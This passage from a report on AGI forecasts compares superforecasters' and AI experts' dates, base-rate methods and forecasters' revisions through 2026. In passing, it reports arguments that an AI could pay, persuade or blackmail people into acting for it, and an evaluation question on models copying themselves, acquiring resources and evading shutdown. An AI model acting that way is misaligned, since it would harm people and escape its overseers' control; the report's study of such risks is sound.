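If the first forecaster also gave rapid progress a 10% chance, the overall figure would drop to 2.6%, slightly below the second forecaster's. Nearly all of the two forecasters' disagreement about growth therefore comes from their different views on the speed of AI progress. Two people can also agree about AI progress but disagree about how quickly businesses will adopt AI. A date for AGI defined by its economic effects, like those from Good Judgment's panel and Samotsvety's first survey, depends on both views.

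The Metaculus community and LEAP's experts agree more closely about economic growth than about dates. Metaculus users expect the world economy to grow by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, though only 35 people have answered that question. LEAP's experts expect advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Each forecast is roughly two and a half times the usual rate, which is about 3% a year for the world economy and 2% for advanced economies.

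## Why have generalist superforecasters expected AGI later than people who work on AI?

In 2022 and 2023, superforecasters who expected AGI late doubted that existing methods would be enough, distrusted the long record of optimism about AI, and thought the world would absorb new technology slowly. Critics suspected that they favoured the status quo by reflex or knew too little about AI. Some superforecasters suspected that people who work on AI are too hopeful about it. Now that the superforecasters on FRI's panel no longer give a later date than its experts, the explanations that hold up best are self-selection into AI work and superforecasters' doubts about how quickly AI would be adopted.

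Most of the evidence comes from three projects. In the XPT, each team wrote up its members' arguments, and Hadshar compiled them. In spring 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks in an FRI project looking for the source of their disagreement. In 2025, FRI and METR ran a small pilot survey on what would happen if AI sped up AI research. Neither of the later projects was designed to forecast when AGI would arrive, so their evidence on timing is indirect.

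### Seventy years without AGI

One XPT team said its members disagreed because some projected recent trends while others took the long view. In Hadshar's compilation, those who took the long view noted that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time. This is an argument from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before.

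Laplace's rule turns the argument into a number. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that before research begins every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years passing without AGI is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

chance of *n* years without AGI = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

and, by the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* years without AGI is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years also pass without AGI, given that the first *n* did. The chance that AGI arrives within those *m* years is therefore

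1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Counting from 1956, *n* is 70 in 2026. The chance of AGI by 2050, when *m* is 24, is 24/95, or about 25%. It reaches 50% in 2097, when *m* equals *n* + 1.

At the start of research, when *n* = 0, the rule gives AGI an absurdly high 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Tom Davidson, in his report for Open Philanthropy, considered this the rule's main flaw, because the inflated starting point also inflates every later estimate. He replaced the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", based on other ambitious technologies that serious research fields had tried to build and on inventions that had transformed work. He called the results semi-informative priors. They use a little information about how hard such projects tend to be, but none about how close AI researchers have come to building AGI.

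If the first-trial probability is 1/*X*, the version Davidson favoured works out as

*m*/(*n* + *m* + *X* − 1)

Setting *X* to 2 reproduces Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle. Seen from 2026, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 12% when *X* is 100, 6% when it is 300 and 2% when it is 1,000, all far below the 25% from Laplace's rule.

The table compares the forecasts that three such rules would have given at the start of 2023 with the final forecasts that Good Judgment's panel made that May, to show how well the rules explain what superforecasters said.

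| AGI by the start of | Laplace's rule | *X* = 100 | *X* = 300 | Good Judgment's panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 23% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| 2070 | 41% | 22% | 11% | 40% |
| 2100 | 53% | 32% | 17% | 60% |

None of the rules matches the panel's forecasts at all three dates. Under every rule, each year without AGI lowers the chance that it arrives the next year. The panel's forecasts imply that this chance rises, from about 0.6% a year before 2043 to about 1.4% a year after that, if AGI has not already arrived. The panel seems to have thought that researchers still had to invent something first, as several XPT teams also wrote. One team expected AGI to need at least one paradigm shift, and probably a few, and noted that the timing of scientific breakthroughs is extremely hard to predict.

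The usual objection to base rates of this kind is that calendar years measure effort poorly. A year in the 1960s, when there were few researchers and computers were weak, counts as much as 2025. Suppose, using invented figures, that the computing power behind the largest AI systems doubled every two years until 2010 and every six months afterwards. Counting each doubling as one attempt gives 27 attempts in the first 54 years and 32 in the next 16. Another decade at the same pace adds 20 more, so Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance (20/80) of AGI by 2036. Counting calendar years instead gives 12% (10/81).

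Davidson found a similar effect with real estimates. In 2020, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. When he assumed a high first-trial probability and a start date of 2000 instead of 1956, those estimates rose to 12%, 25% and 28%. His overall estimate for 2100, which also allowed for AGI being impossible, was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

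Superforecasters were therefore far more confident of AGI this century than Davidson's base rates implied. Base rates may still explain part of the gap between them and AI specialists, if superforecasters gave those rates more weight, but their forecasts had moved most of the way from the base rates toward the specialists' view. Davidson meant his figures to be a starting point for people to adjust as they learned more about AI itself.

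*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two later models, one by Davidson and one by Epoch, that start from the computing power AGI might need rather than calendar time, and then estimate how much AI would speed up its own development. It also notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted, in about 2000, that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. XPT teams had cited Kurzweil's missed predictions for 2019 as a reason for doubt, but counting only his misses can make his record look worse than it is, because it leaves out predictions that haven't come due, such as the one about AGI.

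### A habit that pays on short questions

Superforecasters earned their title on questions that usually closed within months, when the safest answer is often that little will change. Suppose a government has a 3% chance of falling in any given year. Over six months the chance is about 1.5%, and a forecaster who rounds it down to zero loses almost no accuracy. Over 25 years the chance is about 53%. A forecaster who applied the same short-run habit to AGI would expect it much too late.

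The best evidence on this explanation comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It reports an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither group is a representative sample of superforecasters or AI experts.

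The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group took as its precedent the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would keep living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

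Sceptics also pointed out that extinction would require many uncertain steps. Six steps with a 70% chance each, for example, have only a 12% chance of all happening. The concerned group applied the same calculation to survival, which they thought also needed many things to go right. The arithmetic was sound both times, so the conclusion depended on which outcome a person treated as the default. AGI forecasters face the same choice. AGI looks further away to those who count the breakthroughs still to come than to those who expect current trends to continue.

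The sceptics still expected AI to change a great deal. Their median probability of "powerful AI" by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. Anyone who simply assumed that the status quo would continue would have given a far lower probability. If the sceptics had a habit of expecting little change, it affected how fast they thought AI would develop and spread, not whether they thought it would.

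A second piece of evidence is that the XPT's superforecasters gave lower odds of transformative AI than their answers to narrower questions suggest. Some of those questions, such as how much developers would spend on computing, match inputs to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. With the superforecasters' answers plugged in, the model gives a 20% chance that the computing power for transformative AI will be attainable by 2050 and about a 35% chance by 2070. Cotra's own 2020 assumptions give 46% by 2050. Hadshar and FRI report that the superforecasters' direct answers for 2070 were only 13% for AGI and 3.8% for transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes the same pattern with one of Epoch's models, which also gave earlier dates than the forecasters themselves.

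This could be because superforecasters forecast each trend sensibly but were reluctant to accept where the trends lead, or because they thought the models were wrong. Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power, not when they will build the system, and the 3.8% was for economic growth above 15% in a single year. The comparison shows that superforecasters' dates did not simply follow from their views on computing, but it can't show whether they were right to discount the models.

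### Did they know too little about AI?

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. Some superforecasters acknowledged the limits of their expertise. When asked about the future price of computing, one sceptic in the 2023 collaboration invited others to correct a forecast made "completely outside of my area of expertise".

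FRI designed the collaboration partly to test this. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, on why this may be the most important century in history. Most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants could do this well.

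Afterwards, the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore can't explain much of the disagreement about risk. Differences in technical knowledge still could, because eighty hours of reading and debate won't teach anyone to judge whether a new training method will scale. These forecasts were also about catastrophe, not about when AGI would arrive, so Good Judgment's earlier review is more relevant to timing. In that review, superforecasters with AI expertise gave advanced agentic AI a somewhat higher chance than those without it, but the groups were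 too small for the difference to mean much.

XPT teams also knew what AI specialists expected. Their write-ups cite Cotra, Karnofsky, the AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus questions. One team suggested deferring somewhat to people who had thought hard about the subject, but its members probably believed Metaculus was underestimating how hard it is for one system to do many different things. Another team answered that DeepMind's Gato, a single model trained on a wide variety of tasks, had already shown this to be possible. Deeper technical knowledge might well have helped with these disputes. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a commenter replying to a reader guessed that Samotsvety's members had more technical expertise than the XPT's superforecasters and had spent longer on AI. That would fit Samotsvety's earlier dates.

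The 2025 pilot gives a better idea of how much disagreement comes from differing expectations about AI's abilities. METR and FRI surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters. All eight experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research. The main question was whether the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029, meaning that progress over some two-year period would match all the progress made in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

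The unit of progress was "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

| Chance of progress three times as fast before 2029 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
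| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When both groups assumed the same advance in ability, the gap between their forecasts shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. The simplest reading is that the experts had already more or less assumed such an advance in their original answer, while many superforecasters doubted it. Assuming strong results on research tasks that take about a day made little difference, because many participants in both groups already expected AI to reach that level by 2027.

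The gap remained under some assumptions. When asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. There were also so few participants, with answers that sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, that one or two people could have moved any of these medians.

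The 2023 collaboration at first seems to contradict the pilot, because its participants found no question that did much to reduce their disagreement about AI risk. They considered about 250 ideas for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and could change their views. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar body would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In one typical pair, the concerned member gave a 22.9% chance of catastrophe, which would rise to 30.5% after a yes and fall to 19.4% after a no. The sceptic would stay near 0.2% either way. Given how likely the pair thought each answer was, they could expect the gap between them to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%.

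The two studies asked different questions, however. The pilot asked how fast AI would improve, and evidence of what AI can do largely settled that. The collaboration asked whether AI would destroy civilisation, and similar evidence hardly helped. If the same holds for AGI dates, superforecasters and experts should agree more on dates as AI improves, even if they never agree on what AGI will do. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI's own summary, adds a reason not to read too much into the 5%. People who disagree this strongly probably have no single question that would settle the matter, or they would already disagree less.

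### From a capable system to a changed world

The two sides in the 2023 collaboration agreed that powerful AI was coming this century but expected very different things to follow.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but people don't widely deploy it | 20.4% | 4% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
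| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' highest forecast on the economic growth question, 11.2%, was below the concerned group's lowest, 15%. The 405-year gap in the last row is harder to interpret because three of the eleven sceptics answered "never" and the question is about who holds power, not what AI can do.

Rosenberg and colleagues later asked some of the sceptics what they expected to happen during those centuries. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought that robots would lag behind software and that developers might run short of useful training data. They also thought powerful AI might cost too much, or societies might choose not to use it. The concerned group replied that an AI would not need robots if it could pay, persuade or blackmail people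 into acting for it, and that human-level AI would speed up the research needed to remove the remaining obstacles. One member of the concerned group still called the delay in fitting AI into the economy the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point.

The same split appeared in the pilot two years later. Superforecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the experts gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap didn't close. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and many thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such extreme events.

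XPT teams listed obstacles that could delay the technology itself. Fear of AI might lead to restrictive laws. Criminals and hostile states might poison AI training data or sabotage data centers. Citing an AI Impacts estimate, one team warned that spending on the largest training runs could not keep growing at the same rate, because by 2023 or 2024 it would exceed the total budgets of the biggest companies. Teams noted that war could halt research, but could also speed it up by starting an arms race. One team suggested that we might live in a simulation whose creators won't let us build AGI.

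How far these doubts should move an AGI date depends on the definition. Slow adoption matters a great deal if AGI has to transform the economy, as it did under the definition Good Judgment's panel used. It probably explains much of why that panel's final forecasts for 2070 were 40% for AGI but 80% for advanced agentic AI. Slow adoption can't explain why the XPT's superforecasters put "advanced AI" 14 years later than the AI experts did, because that milestone required only that someone build a system, test it and make it publicly known. War, regulation and cost could still have delayed it. Two teams also noted that developers might never bother to train a system on *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the four tests, but the superforecasters and the experts had the same reason to allow for that.

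### Who chooses to work on AI

People who work on AI may also give early dates for AGI for reasons that have little to do with evidence. XPT teams argued that experts tend to be optimistic about the pace of their own field, and that most past predictions about AI had been too optimistic.

Selection alone could produce a large difference between the two groups' forecasts. If 10% of computer scientists expected AGI within a decade, and those people were five times as likely as their colleagues to join an AI lab, they would make up about 36% of the lab's staff, even if nobody there had learned anything new or slanted their answers. New recruits then work among people who share their view, which may make it feel better established than it is.

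AI labs that say AGI is near can also more easily raise billions of dollars and hire people who want to help build it. Their employees often own shares, so they benefit too. These incentives can influence even sincere forecasts, because people find it easier to believe a forecast that makes their work look important and their shares valuable.

But the same pattern would appear if the insiders were right. Lab staff see models months before the public does, and someone who understood the technology unusually well might both expect AGI soon and want to work on it. A survey that asked people for their forecasts before they joined a lab and again a few years later would help separate selection from inside knowledge. Without one, the best evidence is that AI researchers in general expect AGI later than lab staff do. In the 2023 survey, even the earlier of their two medians, the one for tasks, was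 2047. This suggests that working on AI does not by itself make people expect AGI within a few years, though working at a leading lab might, or such labs might attract people who already expect it.

Superforecasters are selected too, for success on short-term questions, which reward caution about sudden change. The XPT's reciprocal scoring also gave anyone with an unusually early date a reason to move it closer to the group's forecast.

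In the 2023 collaboration, each side relied heavily on its own kind of expert. For both groups, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential risk, the typical concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it wouldn't affect their forecast. Participants probably meant that a change of mind among people they trusted would point to new evidence, not that they would follow the crowd. Still, neither side treated the other's experts as a reliable guide, which helps explain why so few people changed their views after weeks of well-informed discussion.

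### Which explanations still fit?

In December 2025, the fourth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but that where they differed, experts still tended to expect more progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*). The differences were small. Asked when three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth $10 billion, experts gave 2032 and superforecasters 2033. Five months later, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reported that the superforecasters' date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

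A fixed reliance on base rates does not fit the superforecasters' answers. In 2026, a forecaster who used only Laplace's rule would give AGI a 23% chance by 2047, while the superforecasters' answers imply 40%. The rule also gives AGI a 51% chance by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then. That date is almost the same as the superforecasters' answers, but only because it assumes AGI arrives by 2100. A stubborn attachment to the status quo fits no better, though either tendency could have made superforecasters slower to react to AI progress in 2022.

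Superforecasters' lack of knowledge about AI could explain a gap that closes over time. In 2022, judging AI progress meant following research papers, but by 2026 anyone could test a leading model on their own work, and superforecasters are good at using public evidence. The pilot also supports this explanation, because its superforecasters came close to the experts once they had to assume a particular advance in AI's abilities. This doesn't show that the XPT's superforecasters were wrong, since AI specialists could have had better information and still been too optimistic.

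Superforecasters' doubts about AI adoption are a plausible explanation for their later dates. FRI's 2026 definition of AGI mostly leaves adoption out, so people who disagree about the effects of AI can still agree on when AGI will arrive. If the definition required economic transformation, superforecasters might well give a later date than AI specialists again.

The gap may also depend on how the experts were selected. In August 2025, the pilot's superforecasters had much longer timelines than its experts, only months before the AGI forecasts of the panel's superforecasters and experts converged. All the pilot's experts had experience forecasting AI trends, whereas the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, and few of them work at leading labs. Superforecasters may therefore now agree with the broad community of people who study AI while still expecting AGI much later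 than the people who build the most advanced systems.

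## How did forecasting teams revise their dates as AI advanced?

Forecasters who have published several AGI dates mostly moved them earlier between 2022 and early 2025, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. There is little record of how the superforecaster teams revised their own dates. Samotsvety changed its definition of AGI between its only two rounds, Good Judgment's panel made its last updates in May 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, first gave a date for AGI in spring 2026. LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact on society, and its superforecasters raised their answers about twice as much as its experts did. Eli Lifland, a founder of Samotsvety, is the best source for revised dates because he has kept forecasting and has explained most of his changes.

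### Lifland's dates from 2021 to 2026

Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In early 2026 they reviewed their old statements and listed the median year each had given for AGI at the time. The table draws on that list, from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Lifland | Lifland's reason | Kokotajlo |
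|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought people in AI were biased towards early dates | 2029 |
| 2022 | 2050 (July) | He and other forecasters had underestimated progress on two benchmarks | 2027 (December) |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress | 2027 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | – |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his own model, and high scores on AI research tasks | 2027 (January 2025) |
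| April 2025 | 2031 | Final results from that model | 2028 |
| July–August 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools slowed programmers down | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model | 2030 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Adjusted the new model's results | December 2030 |

Lifland's first big revision came before ChatGPT. In July 2022 he concluded that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. This is the clearest case in the table of a forecaster changing a long-term forecast because a short-term one was wrong. The largest revision, from 2050 to 2038, came over a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he made it.

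He was candid about why he changed his forecast in mid-2024. In 2021 he had discounted the early dates given by people who work on AI, and three years later he moved towards their view partly because he was spending time with them. They may have given him good arguments, but his change can't count as independent support for their dates.

Kokotajlo expected AGI by 2029 before ChatGPT came out. His median fell to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, and stayed at 2027 for two years while GPT-4 and its successors appeared. He wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected. The same models moved Lifland's date by more than a decade but hardly moved Kokotajlo's, because they didn't surprise him much.

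In late 2024 and early 2025, AI companies were releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models helped persuade Lifland to move his date earlier, but Kokotajlo moved his later by a year. The gains from training ever larger models on text seemed to be slowing, and Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had convinced him that AI would need extra time to get from high benchmark scores to real engineering work. The gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three years by April 2025, with most of the change coming from Lifland's revisions.

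Some of the early shortening in Lifland's timelines may also come from a change in definition. His 2021 and 2022 forecasts appear to be for transformative AI, while his recent ones are for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work.

### The milestones behind the headlines

Since 2025, the AI Futures Project has forecast a series of steps towards AGI, and news reports often confuse them.

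| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of the company's computing budget |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automates AI research completely, including the choice of experiments, so that human researchers add nothing |
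| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Only the last of these resembles AGI, and the project uses it as its definition. It demands more ability than LEAP's definition does.

The dates for the steps are linked because each advance in AI can speed up the next. Once AI can do all the coding at an AI company, the company can run experiments faster and should sooner develop an AI that also chooses experiments well, a skill the project calls research taste. If better taste produces better AI quickly enough, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. The process slows down if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than taste improves, or if experiments need more computing power than the company has.

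### April 2025: the same method, five years apart

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecasts published alongside it gave later dates. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch each gave a date for the arrival of a superhuman coder. FutureSearch's date combined the forecasts of three professional forecasters.

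| Forecaster | Median from the main model | Overall median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 | 2026–2040 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

They all used the same model. It estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take up to about eight hours, then adds the time needed to close several gaps between those tidy tasks and real work.

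FutureSearch thought the gaps were wider. According to Schwarz in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the biggest disagreement was over how long AI would take to learn to work without ready-made feedback, such as tests that show whether a program runs correctly. FutureSearch estimated 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates averaged 4.5 months. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, researchers can hardly produce and check training examples of such projects much faster than that. FutureSearch also expected more trouble with very large codebases, a slower fall in running costs, and problems in getting many AI agents to coordinate. Together, its estimates added 39 months.

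FutureSearch's team included Tolga Bilge, one of the superforecasters in Samotsvety's September 2022 round. So even people with links to the same small forecasting group forecast dates that were years apart when they worked from the same spreadsheet of gaps.

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a simpler method, which extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A short calculation shows how much of the resulting date depends on judgement. In early 2025, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks of 10 working years, or about 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long, which takes about 16.3 doublings. If each doubling takes *d* months, *n* doublings take

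*nd* months

but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take

*d*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

With *d* at 4.5 months, the first formula gives 73 months, or spring 2031, and the second gives 37 months, or spring 2028, three years earlier. Under the second formula the total can never exceed 45 months, so AI would meet even a requirement of a million years by the end of 2028. Lifland gave steady growth and accelerating growth a 45% chance each, and the data available in 2025 were not enough to show which was right.

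In May 2025, Lifland revised this method's median from 2027 to 2029 in response to reader feedback, although AI had barely changed since publication a month earlier.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

By autumn 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put it at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. The scenario starts in April 2025, so its events of January 2027 come 21 months in. At 65% speed, they would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027, and the superintelligence at the end of the scenario would arrive in mid-2029. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, so part of the apparent shortfall in 2025 had come from incomplete data. At the revised pace, the two dates would be summer 2027 and the end of 2028.

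In December 2025, AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this mainly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research before it fully automates coding. These improvements to the model changed the group's views more than anything that had happened in AI since April.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder. He pushed this back to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

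Lifland's move from 2030 in April to 2032 suggests a delay of about two years, but the milestone had also changed, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the forecasters describes an automated coder as somewhat easier to achieve. If Lifland's views had not changed, he should have given it an earlier date, so his real revision was probably larger than two years.

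### The delay that newspapers reported

In early 2026, several newspapers reported that *AI 2027*'s lead author had moved his predicted date later. He had, but the newspapers compared different statistics and, in some cases, different people's forecasts.

The year in the scenario's title was the authors' most likely single year, not their median. The two can differ by years when a forecast has a long tail. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2029. Some articles compared 2027 with a third statistic, the new model's output when every input was set to its middle value. The project's website showed that output using Lifland's inputs, but the articles treated it as Kokotajlo's view. His own median for AGI had moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

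In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing the scenario in 2024. By the time they published, he says, the median had moved later and the title was out of date, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

### Coding agents and the return to earlier dates

In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to about mid-2030. They cited newly tested models, especially Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a jump in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. METR had also improved its set of tasks, and the new version showed a faster trend.

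Kokotajlo changed two of his inputs. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time of AI's task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The effect of each change can be roughly calculated from the 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours that LEAP's organisers recorded in April 2026 and a working year of about 2,000 hours.

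| Doubling time | Task length needed | Doublings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.0 | 66 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.0 | 48 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.4 | 42 months |

In this simple version, the faster trend moves the date 18 months earlier and the easier requirement moves it another 6. Most of the revision therefore came from the trend, which METR can measure, though the forecasters still had to decide how much weight to give a few recent AI models. The full model gives earlier dates than the table because it also allows progress to accelerate.

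FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) makes a smaller revision, moving the date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The reasons include the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and several political events that resembled the AI 2027 scenario, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The political events are weak evidence about coding, since a government can have a dispute with an AI company whether or not AI is about to surpass human coders. The size of the revision is also unclear, because FutureSearch's overall median in 2025 was November 2033, and the 2032 date came from its model alone. The change could be one year or more than two.

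### November 2026

The sharpest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

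All the forecasters in the group now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In December 2025, Lifland had given an automated coder, a much easier milestone, only a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027.

Most of the group's methods gave a date in 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how the group handled uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from employees' estimates of how much more they got done with AI. The group also kept only the runs of its existing model that matched METR's estimate. Their median was February 2027, but it moved later when the runs also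 had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

These results agree well, but they share much of their evidence, since both METR's estimate and the automation figures concern a single company. METR also gave a wide range, and would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The factor of 1.7 is about 2 raised to the power of 0.8. The same calculation turns METR's range into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and a true value near the bottom would call for a much smaller revision. The February date has a further weakness, because it rests on a small part of a model that had just failed to predict the present. Lifland and colleagues considered the matter urgent, so they published before they had worked out why the model was wrong.

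The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but not their full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the revisions were overdue because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asked why anyone had needed METR's visit to believe them.

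### Did other forecasters move the same way?

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about 15 forecasters, mostly individuals, who have each published at least two dates with some measure of uncertainty. From 2023 to early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. Tamay Besiroglu, a former Epoch researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, was an exception. During 2025, most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Dario Amodei, the Metaculus community and Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved their dates earlier.

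The tracker is good evidence of whether forecasts moved earlier or later, but poor evidence of how far they moved. It is meant to cover the automation of most purely cognitive work, but it includes dates for anything reasonably close, such as superhuman coders. It also rounds the forecasts to four points in time. And it can't show what people who published only one date now think, or whether those who published nothing in early 2026 had seen no reason to change their forecasts.

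The forecasts are not independent, because many of the forecasters read the same METR charts, use the same models and argue with one another. When they all shifted to earlier dates in the spring of 2026, they were probably reacting to the same development, the progress of coding agents.

### What LEAP's returning panelists changed

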